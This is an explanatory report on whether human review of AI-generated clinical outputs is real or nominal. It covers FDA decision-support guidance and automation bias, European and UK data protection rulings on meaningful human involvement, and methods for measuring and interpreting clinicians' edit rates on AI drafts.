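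The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) discussed automation bias under Criterion 3. The agency argued that the bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer, because users tend to accept it without considering other information, and that urgency makes the bias worse. It used both points to explain why software that gives a specific output, or supports an urgent decision, fails Criterion 3.

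In the text of 29 January 2026, the FDA keeps the same definition under Criterion 4 and the point about urgency, but drops the argument about single answers. In 2022 it cited a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings for that argument, and it now cites the same paper for the point about urgency. The FDA gives no reason in the guidance for dropping the argument. The deletion matters more than the change in citation because, in the same revision, the FDA began to tolerate some software that gives a single answer.

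The FDA made these changes in the version of 6 January. Gonzalez and Newberger, writing two days later, already noted that the guidance discussed automation bias under Criterion 4. The 6 January version still stated that time-critical software fails Criterion 3, which an analysis in the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA deleted that statement on 29 January, and its revision table describes the deletion as a minor correction. Several of the guidance's example devices still fail "Criterion 3 or 4" partly because they support urgent decisions.

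| | September 2022 | 6 January 2026 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main discussion of automation bias | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 4 |
| Argument that single answers encourage the bias | Included | Dropped | Dropped |
| Software that gives one specific answer | Device | Fails Criterion 3, but the FDA won't enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met | Same |
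| Software for urgent decisions | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4, with a leftover reference under Criterion 3 | Fails Criterion 4, with the leftover reference deleted but some examples still citing both |

The FDA also changed some of its examples. In 2022, it counted a program that picked a specific chemotherapy drug from the patient's diagnosis and biopsy results as a device. Under the 2026 guidance, a program that tells a doctor that a patient falls within the group for which a chemotherapy drug is approved can be non-device decision support. The FDA removed a program that identifies possible opioid addiction from its list of devices and deleted a sentence under which every risk score failed Criterion 3.

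In January 2025, the FDA rejected a formal petition against its 2022 guidance, according to National Law Review. A year later, it relaxed parts of that guidance without asking for public comment. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

### When one recommendation is enough

The FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it won't enforce the device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can reverse this policy more easily than if it had declared that such software meets the criterion.

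One example is a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA would regulate this program if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Another program assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. The FDA would regulate a version for patients with back pain after an accident, who may need immediate treatment.

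Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should determine that only one option is clinically appropriate. A developer may be able to show that guidelines usually leave one choice, but not that only one is appropriate for a patient whose allergy is missing from the record. Whenever the single recommendation is wrong, another course is appropriate, but the screen shows no alternatives that might prompt the doctor to consider it.

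In three of the examples, the FDA expects the output to be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a health professional: a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, a summary for a radiology or pathology report, and a list of possible diagnoses that may contain only one. It makes more sense to read the phrase as requiring that the doctor be free to revise the draft and responsible for the final version, since a literal reading would require the doctor to change every draft, including the correct ones. On that reading, an edit rate of zero would not by itself disqualify the product, and a high rate would not show that it qualifies. The phrase describes how people are meant to use the software, and the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that they use it that way.

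### A radiology report and two programs

The radiology example shows how the criteria work together. In it, a radiologist examines a chest scan and dictates the size and shape of a nodule in the right lung. A program turns the dictation into a summary for the patient's report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines.

The program meets Criterion 1 because it works from the radiologist's words and never processes the scan. It meets Criterion 2 because written findings are medical information. It fails Criterion 3 because it makes a specific recommendation, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if the recommended option is the only clinically appropriate one and the program meets Criterion 4. To meet Criterion 4, the program might name the guideline and its date, and show which of the dictated findings led to the recommendation.

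If the program also measures the nodule on the scan, it fails Criterion 1 and is a device, no matter how clearly it explains its results or how carefully the radiologist checks the measurement. The FDA would also regulate a program that used only the dictation if nobody could verify that the information behind its diagnosis came from well-understood and accepted sources. A developer would have trouble verifying the sources for a language model that relied on its general training without reference to a named guideline.

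Software that works from text can still be a device. Two of the FDA's other examples use a radiologist's reported findings on a patient with a suspected stroke. One identifies whether to start a particular drug, and the other whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Both are devices because they give specific directions for urgent decisions.

The distinction between text and image has some merit as a precaution against automation bias. A radiologist who has already examined the scan may notice if the software's summary puts a nodule in the wrong lung. If the software supplies the measurement, the radiologist may see its answer before forming a view. But the FDA draws the line by type of data, regardless of whether the doctor or the software assesses the case first. A program that suggests a diagnosis from written records can therefore qualify under the guidance even if it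 influences a doctor who has not yet thought about the case.

### Where do notes and replies to patients fall?

If the clinic with the drafting tool were in the United States, the tool might not need to meet the four criteria, provided it only writes up what the doctor and patient said. According to Covington, the FDA has previously indicated that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, not decision support. It is unclear how far that category extends.

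When the software adds a diagnosis or treatment plan that the doctor never mentioned, the note is harder to describe as administrative. The addition is a recommendation, even if the software presents it as part of the record. The doctor may not recognise it as advice, since a plan in a draft note looks like something the doctor has already decided. To qualify as non-device decision support, the software would have to let the doctor see where the plan came from, for instance by marking it as a suggestion and linking it to the relevant guideline and facts about the patient.

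How a tool uses the recording may also affect whether it counts as a device. The FDA treats a program as a device if it analyses the sound of a person coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. Turning speech into text seems very different from that, but a tool that inferred shortness of breath from the patient's voice would be much more similar.

Another difficulty is that the replies are written for patients, and software that makes recommendations to patients fails Criterion 3. The clinic's supplier could reasonably argue that the doctor is the user, since nothing goes out until the doctor sends it, but the guidance doesn't address this argument. The argument would fail if the clinic switched on a feature that sent some replies automatically. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals and referral letters among the products that the FDA has yet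 to address, and draft replies raise similar questions.

Even when the doctor is the user, a reply that tells a patient to keep taking a drug gives one specific treatment instruction. It would need the FDA's enforcement discretion, so it would have to be the only clinically appropriate answer. It would also have to meet Criterion 4, which a paragraph of advice without sources could hardly do. A reply to a patient who reports chest pain might fail because the decision is urgent. A reply confirming an appointment raises none of these problems, so one inbox could contain both administrative messages and medical advice.

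The safety lead should ask the supplier which functions it considers administrative, which it considers non-device decision support, and which depend on enforcement discretion. The supplier should also be able to show what the doctor sees on screen for each one. "Not a medical device" is a legal classification that the developer has usually made itself, and the FDA may never have examined the product.

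### Intended review and actual review

The statute concerns what the software is *intended* to enable. A program can meet Criterion 4 even if no doctor at a particular hospital ever opens the sources behind its advice. An image-analysis program doesn't become non-device decision support because a radiologist carefully checks everything it produces. A product's status is therefore no evidence of how often its users catch its errors.

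Whether software is regulated as a device affects who will look for errors after the sale. Device manufacturers have continuing duties, such as reporting deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. Software that isn't a device doesn't carry those duties, and the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for software under enforcement discretion. If the drafting tool began to leave allergies out of its notes, the device rules might not require the supplier to tell the FDA.

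Monitoring then falls to the clinic and the vendor. The vendor can compare drafts from many clinics but may never learn what happened to the patients. The clinic knows its own patients but doesn't know whether other clinics have found the same error. A contract can help by requiring the vendor to report serious errors found elsewhere and to announce model changes before they take effect. The clinic would still need to measure whether its own doctors catch the remaining errors.

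### What the FDA asks of AI that is a device

If the software is a device, the FDA can require evidence about it before it goes on sale. For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the agency has long reviewed studies comparing doctors' readings with and without it. These studies measure how doctors and the software perform together, which Criterion 4 doesn't require. They can reveal automation bias only if they report separately how doctors performed when the software was wrong.

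The FDA's general guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft as of October 2026. The agency published the draft in January 2025 to cover marketing submissions and how such devices are managed over their whole life. If finalised, it would be the first comprehensive guidance of its kind, according to 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalising it among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI.

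In 2025 the FDA also sought comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use. The topics included human-AI interaction and the events that should trigger a reassessment (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed framework that rates risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

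Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of software functions, from giving non-directive information to acting under supervision to acting autonomously. The scale makes sense, but two hospitals could use the same supervised product and have very different detection rates.

The FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if monitoring afterwards were robust. For a tool that drafts text, that monitoring would need to cover the reviewers as well as the software, because errors they missed would otherwise never enter the data. The paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate regulatory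 expectations. The paper drew more than 500 comments with a wide range of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A supplier can't yet point to an established FDA standard for reviewing AI-written drafts. It also has no precedent to copy, since MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### Is the line in the right place?

One argument for leaving reviewable software outside device regulation is that regulation takes time and money, which can delay clinics' access to useful tools. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools, and it wants software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device kept out of the new framework. The Chamber represents device makers and software developers, among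 others, so its position is unsurprising, but its concern about delay is valid.

Another argument for the exclusion is based on professional judgement. Doctors consult textbooks, guidelines and colleagues without asking the FDA to approve each source, and their training is supposed to equip them to weigh what they read. Software that shows its sources is more like a textbook than an infusion pump. The exclusion also gives developers a good reason to explain their products.

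The new policy on single recommendations also has a practical justification. As Covington explains, the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Adding inferior treatments to a list is a poor defence against automation bias and could introduce new errors. Some lawyers also doubted that the FDA had the authority for its stricter approach. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) argued that the FDA had added conditions to Criterion 3 that are not in the statute.

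The main objection is that people who can review a recommendation won't necessarily review it well. The students in Skitka's experiment had instruments that gave them an excellent basis for independent review by the standard of Criterion 4, yet they often followed the wrong advice. A doctor reading a recommendation with a link to a guideline has a weaker basis for review, because the guideline can't show that the software misread the patient's record.

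Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that developers have not properly validated. In the guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe their validation studies, but the four criteria set no minimum accuracy for the software or for a doctor using it.

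Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only the 2004 aeronautics paper, which predates the widespread use of smartphones. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the clinical studies that Goddard reviewed provide better support for the concern. They also link over-reliance to time pressure and heavy workloads, so citing them would have given the FDA a stronger case for asking about doctors' working conditions as well as the urgency of the decision.

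The FDA's line is a defensible way to decide which products to examine first. It is a much weaker reason to believe that review protects patients, especially when software gives a single answer, a case where the agency has dropped its own warning without explaining why. A usability test that included wrong recommendations would address much of this weakness at modest cost. The FDA could recommend such a test for products that rely on its enforcement discretion, and a hospital can ask for the results before it buys.

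## When data protection law counts human involvement as real

The FDA can classify a program without finding out whether any doctor checks its advice, but courts and regulators that apply data protection law often have to find out whether a person checks a program's output. European law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company has a strong reason to say that a person made the decision. Judges and regulators have had to work out when that is true and when the person's involvement was only a formality.

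This law covers only decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it excludes many drafting tools and probably most of what the clinic's tool does. Its tests are still worth using elsewhere, because they distinguish real from nominal review more directly than the AI Act or the FDA's guidance does.

### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, interpreted this right in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed in 2018.

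The regulators treat the article as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects. It has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

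An organisation can't escape the prohibition by "fabricating human involvement". The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses.

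The phrase "actual influence" is hard to apply to a reviewer who studies every file and always agrees with the system because it is always right, since the outcomes would be the same without the reviewer. The guidelines suggest a sensible answer by treating a decision as human if someone reviews the system's recommendation and takes account of other factors before deciding. On that reading, the reviewer need not disagree with the system at any particular rate but has to weigh each case, which is hard to verify because nobody else can see it happen.

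### Which drafts are decisions?

Cancelling a contract or denying child benefit has a legal effect. According to the Article 29 Working Party, similarly significant decisions could include those that affect someone's credit, job prospects or access to health services.

*What is ADM?* (2026), from the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives two examples of how the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply, and the clinic's tool falls between them. Using generative AI to summarise a meeting is usually outside the rules, because the summary is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. A hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency is covered if no person is meaningfully involved.

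A visit note and a reply confirming an appointment both resemble the meeting summary. A reply refusing a patient an urgent appointment is closer to the hospital example. The legal category doesn't closely match the potential harm. A wrong dose in a visit note could do more harm than a refused loan, but the note records care and doesn't determine whether the patient can receive it. Other data protection duties, such as keeping personal data accurate, still apply to the note.

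### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice had to rule on what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind it and for the erasure of data. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

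Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks Article 22(1) into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, or that refusing credit is the kind of outcome the article covers. But SCHUFA only sent the score to a bank, which then decided whether to lend.

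The Court considered how the bank used the score, relying on the Wiesbaden court's account that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". In a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes, the judges reasoned that companies could circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection if only the bank's act counted as a decision and the score was mere preparation. The agency could attribute the refusal to the bank, which could attribute it to its employee. The bank would also usually be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

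The Court therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

The judges set no percentage for "draws strongly", and they didn't examine how carefully any bank employee read a file or how often the scores were right. A bank could draw strongly on scores whether they were excellent or poor. That makes sense for a rule about people's rights, since an applicant who is scored accurately can still have nobody to argue with. A high rate of agreement can therefore matter in law even though, as with the Durham officers, it doesn't prove automation bias.

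The involvement of three separate parties was important to the Court's reasoning, so the judgment may not fully apply to a clinic that runs its own software. But if the clinic's supplier began to score incoming messages for urgency, and receptionists turned away nearly every patient with a low score, the clinic could not safely assume that a receptionist's click made the decision a human one.

### What Uber offered as proof

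The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human reviewers themselves in April 2023, in three linked judgments on drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted information about the personal data behind the decision. They lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company about the deactivation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber notified them that the decision was final and that their accounts could not be reactivated (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*).

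Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, which employees in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before the company deactivated an account. The lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Uber had given too little evidence of the employees' qualifications and what they contributed, and none of them had spoken to the drivers. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

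Uber's procedure required two people to agree, much as the AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but this didn't persuade the court that either had made a judgement. A file for each driver would have been better evidence if it had shown what the reviewer looked at, which innocent explanations they considered and why they rejected them.

The ruling depended on the specific facts of the case, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes, so it did not condemn human review in general. The drivers' case was about access to information, and the judges did not need to establish how many of the fraud accusations were false. A court can find that review was nominal without knowing what share of errors the reviewers caught.

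The other two judgments are less informative about reviewers. One concerned how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. In the Ola case, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator. Such systems act constantly and quickly, so it is hard to claim that an employee weighs each result. In a more recent class action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), the claimants allege that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human intervention.

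Because Uber failed to prove real review, the appeal court ordered it to explain the main factors behind the decisions and the weight each carried. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, and the penalties came to €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

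In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package on data rules, separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. The amended article would list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use, because a company could rely on it even if a person could have taken the same decision.

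The proposal keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and doesn't define human involvement. If lawmakers adopted it unchanged, more companies could automate openly, and fewer would need to claim that a person had decided. Any that still claimed this would face the same question as Uber. As of spring 2026 the EU had not loosened its limits, but the UK had, according to Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

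### The UK test of "meaningful human involvement"

Britain wrote the test into statute in Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't qualify.

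The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards (Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Health data remains under tighter control, so clinics gain less from the reform than shops do.

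The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The clinic would always pass that test, since every draft goes to a doctor first, but under the general test an opportunity that nobody uses isn't enough.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, lists what the person involved should do or have:

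- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks can be a good way to measure how well reviewers perform, but they don't suffice as review, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

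The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* also distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which people can request after an automated one. A clinic that reviewed refused appointments only when patients complained would be offering intervention, and would miss every patient who assumed the refusal was correct.

This guidance may change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. It was still not final in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry much more weight than ordinary guidance.

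### Automation bias and how often reviewers disagree

In its AI guidance *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the ICO warns that a tool meant only to support decisions can come to count in law as solely automated if automation bias leads its users to stop questioning the output. The guidance predates the 2025 Act but calls for much the same kind of human involvement. The ICO doesn't consider training a sufficient remedy, and wants organisations to plan for the bias when they design the system. It also says reviewers should have a sense of how often the system could be wrong, and be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it.

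Under the guidance, it also matters whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks. If both have only the same data, the review may arguably not be meaningful, because the reviewer considers no additional factors. The clinic's doctors are more likely to have such information when reviewing visit notes, because they were in the room, than when reviewing replies to patients, where they may have only the message and the record that the software has already processed.

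For monitoring, the ICO considers it key to analyse how often reviewers accepted or rejected the output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" them, their decisions may count as solely automated. An organisation whose reviewers routinely agree can therefore use other evidence to show that they really assessed the outputs. The ICO sets no rate of disagreement that would establish whether the assessment was real.

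The ICO's audit toolkit *Human review* recommends a log of overrides with the reasons for them, a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO's *About this guidance* states that organisations face no penalty for ignoring good practice recommendations if they comply with the law in another way, but the ICO's auditors do use the guidance.

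The ICO's work on recruitment shows why it wants more than an organisation's assurance that humans are involved. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. When the ICO looked at employers using automated hiring tools, most of them thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence indicated these employers were often making solely automated decisions.

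In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates job applicants green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and properly reviewed other applicants in the same process.

An average can hide this. Suppose the manager overturns four of ten green ratings and none of 90 red ones. The override rate is 4%, which might look like modest but real scrutiny, yet nobody has properly considered 90 of the 100 applicants. The clinic could have the same problem if its doctors rewrote visit notes carefully but sent short replies almost unread, so it should at least report separate edit rates for the two kinds of draft.

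Logs can cover only some of the factors that courts and regulators use. They show disagreement best, but give the least evidence of whether a reviewer who agreed had thought about the decision.

| Factor | Who uses it | Can logs show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Article 29 Working Party, ICO | Partly. They show that reviewers have made changes, but not whether a junior one felt free to |
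| Competence | Article 29 Working Party, ICO, Amsterdam appeal court | No. This needs training records and tests |
| Access to the relevant information | Article 29 Working Party, ICO | Partly. They may show which files the reviewer opened, but not what they took in |
| Enough time | ICO | Partly. They can show caseload and how long a draft was open, but not attention |
| Record of disagreement | ICO | Yes, for overrides and edits. The reasons appear only if reviewers enter them |

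## Measuring edits and reading the number

To count edits, the clinic needs the original drafts, and not every product keeps them. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. In 2025, the digital rights group EFF found that Draft One didn't store its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for customers. Axon's user guide has since announced that customers can choose to keep the originals from December 2025. The option is off by default, and a police force that leaves it off can't calculate an edit rate.

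### Which drafts count

Suppose the clinic's system drafts 1,000 replies to patients in one month. Doctors open 500 of the drafts, use 100 as the start of their reply, and change 80 of those before sending. The edit rate is then 8% of the drafts generated, 16% of the drafts opened, or 80% of the drafts used.

To assess safety, it is best to calculate the edit rate as a share of the drafts doctors used, because an error in an unused draft can't reach a patient. But this rate leaves out the errors doctors catch when they discard a draft, for example because it recommends the wrong drug, so the clinic should report discarded drafts separately.

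Studies of live systems often report adoption, the share of drafts that people choose to start from. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City and found that use was low, at 19.4%, although it rose from 12% to 20% as the developers refined the model's instructions. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the study covered more than 55,000 messages, and the 19.4% is the share of cases in which someone was shown a draft and clicked "Start with Draft". A nurse who clicked the button and then rewrote every word would still count as using the draft. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

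A Dutch university hospital had a much higher adoption rate. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft for 529 of them (58%), but by the study's measure only 227 replies (about a quarter of the total) kept more than a tenth of the draft. The 58% is a share of replies sent, while the New York figure is a share of drafts shown, so part of the gap may come from that difference.

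Other pilots resemble the one in New York. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list three with adoption rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. In the pilot with 17.5%, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. If both percentages have the same base, staff made minimal or no edits to about 15% of the drafts they used, so a supplier could truthfully quote either 2.6% or 15%.

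### What counts as a change

An edit rate can count a draft as edited if the doctor changed anything in it, or only if the changes pass a threshold, such as 10% of the words. The choice can change the rate substantially. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing data for 960 visit notes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Doctors left 14.9% of the notes untouched, so the edit rate is 85.1% if any change counts. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, so the rate falls below 50% with a threshold of 10%. With a threshold of about 22%, it falls to a quarter.

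To find the share of words changed, software compares the two versions word by word and counts the additions, deletions and substitutions. The supplier in the Davis pilot used this formula:

*share retained = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final note)*

The share changed is whatever was not retained. This works well for light editing but poorly for heavy cutting. A doctor who shortens a 300-word draft to 100 words makes 200 deletions, and dividing by the final length gives a share changed of 200%. A normalised edit distance avoids this by dividing the smallest possible number of edits by the length of the longer version:

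*normalised edit distance = (additions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ words in the longer version*

The same cut now scores 67%, and no edit can score above 100%.

Text-overlap scores instead count the words that two texts share, regardless of order. ROUGE-1, in its usual recall form, divides the shared words by the length of the reference text. BLEU-1 divides them by the length of the text being scored, and normally adds a penalty if that text is short. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used a BLEU-1 score of 0.1 as the cut-off for keeping more than a tenth of the draft. Replies above the cut-off had a median ROUGE-1 score of 0.86. Those below it scored 0.58, which makes it unlikely that clinicians had discarded nearly all of the draft. Even replies that clinicians wrote without a draft scored 0.16, presumably because two polite answers to the same question share some words by chance.

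None of these scores reflects what the changed words mean. The table compares three possible edits to a 200-word draft. "Overlap" is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the final version.

| Edit | Any change? | Normalised edit distance | Over a 10% threshold? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one wrong dose | Yes | 0.5% | No | 99.5% |
| Swap two drug names that the draft had mixed up | Yes | 1% | No | 100% |
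| Delete 40 words of small talk | Yes | 20% | Yes | 80% |

Only the deletion of small talk passes the threshold. The overlap score does not change at all when the drug names are swapped, although "stop ibuprofen and start paracetamol" is the opposite of "stop paracetamol and start ibuprofen".

Even a very low threshold for counting an edit can miss a correction. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) treated two sentences as equal if their similarity score was at least 97 out of 100. That is reasonable for a study of words such as "likely" and "possibly". But if a clinic applied the same cutoff to character similarity, the software would record no change when a clinician added a missing zero to a dose in a 60-character sentence, because the versions would still be more than 98% similar.

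Edit rates also depend on which records are excluded. Zhou and colleagues began with 98,311 pairs of draft and final sections and kept 62,811, after removing those with no text from the clinician or no recorded specialty. If some sections were empty because doctors had rejected the draft, the data omit the strongest form of disagreement. This does little harm to a study of wording, but a clinic that copied the rule would fail to count some of the errors its doctors caught.

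*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) calls edit distances "superficial metrics". In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to count content instead. They split a clinician's own reply into sentences and used a language model to look for matching content in the AI draft. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, precision is the share of the draft that the clinician wouldn't need to delete, and the combined score is their harmonic mean. Small models without special adaptation averaged only 0.10 on one set of real messages. This measure improves on edit distance by ignoring harmless rewording. But it compares the draft with a separately written reply, so it predicts how much editing a draft needs, not how much a busy doctor would actually do.

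### Whole notes or sections

A visit note usually has several sections, such as the history, examination and plan. If a note has four sections and a doctor has a 40% chance of editing each one, independently of the others, the edit rate is 40% by section but 87% by note. Longer notes will also tend to have higher edit rates because they give the doctor more to change.

Doctors change some sections of a note more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 draft sections with their final versions at the University of California, Irvine, using a dictionary of everyday and clinical terms to track changes. Doctors deleted an average of about 19 everyday terms from each history but only three from each examination. The clinic should therefore calculate the edit rate by section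 where it can, especially for the plan, where a wrong dose is most likely to lead to a wrong prescription.

### Sorting edits by what they change

The clinic can read a sample of edits and sort them instead of counting words. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* with 200 notes by 73 clinicians at Irvine. Software marked 1,804 word-level changes. The researchers grouped these into 713 edit units so that coders could see what each change meant. A unit was the smallest run of whole sentences that contained a change, and it could have several codes. One type of edit was a change to a diagnosis, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy".

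Most of the edits concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes to abbreviations appeared in 4.5% and changes to tone in 3.1%. The researchers didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so the study doesn't show that doctors were mostly correcting dangerous errors. One medication edit replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg", which looks like it fixed a real mistake. Another replaced the brand name Lexapro with the drug's generic name, escitalopram.

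We can't calculate an edit rate from this study either, because it sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. Sorting the edits was also difficult. The eight coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.568, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. If a clinic gives the job to one person, a colleague would probably sort a fair number of the same edits differently.

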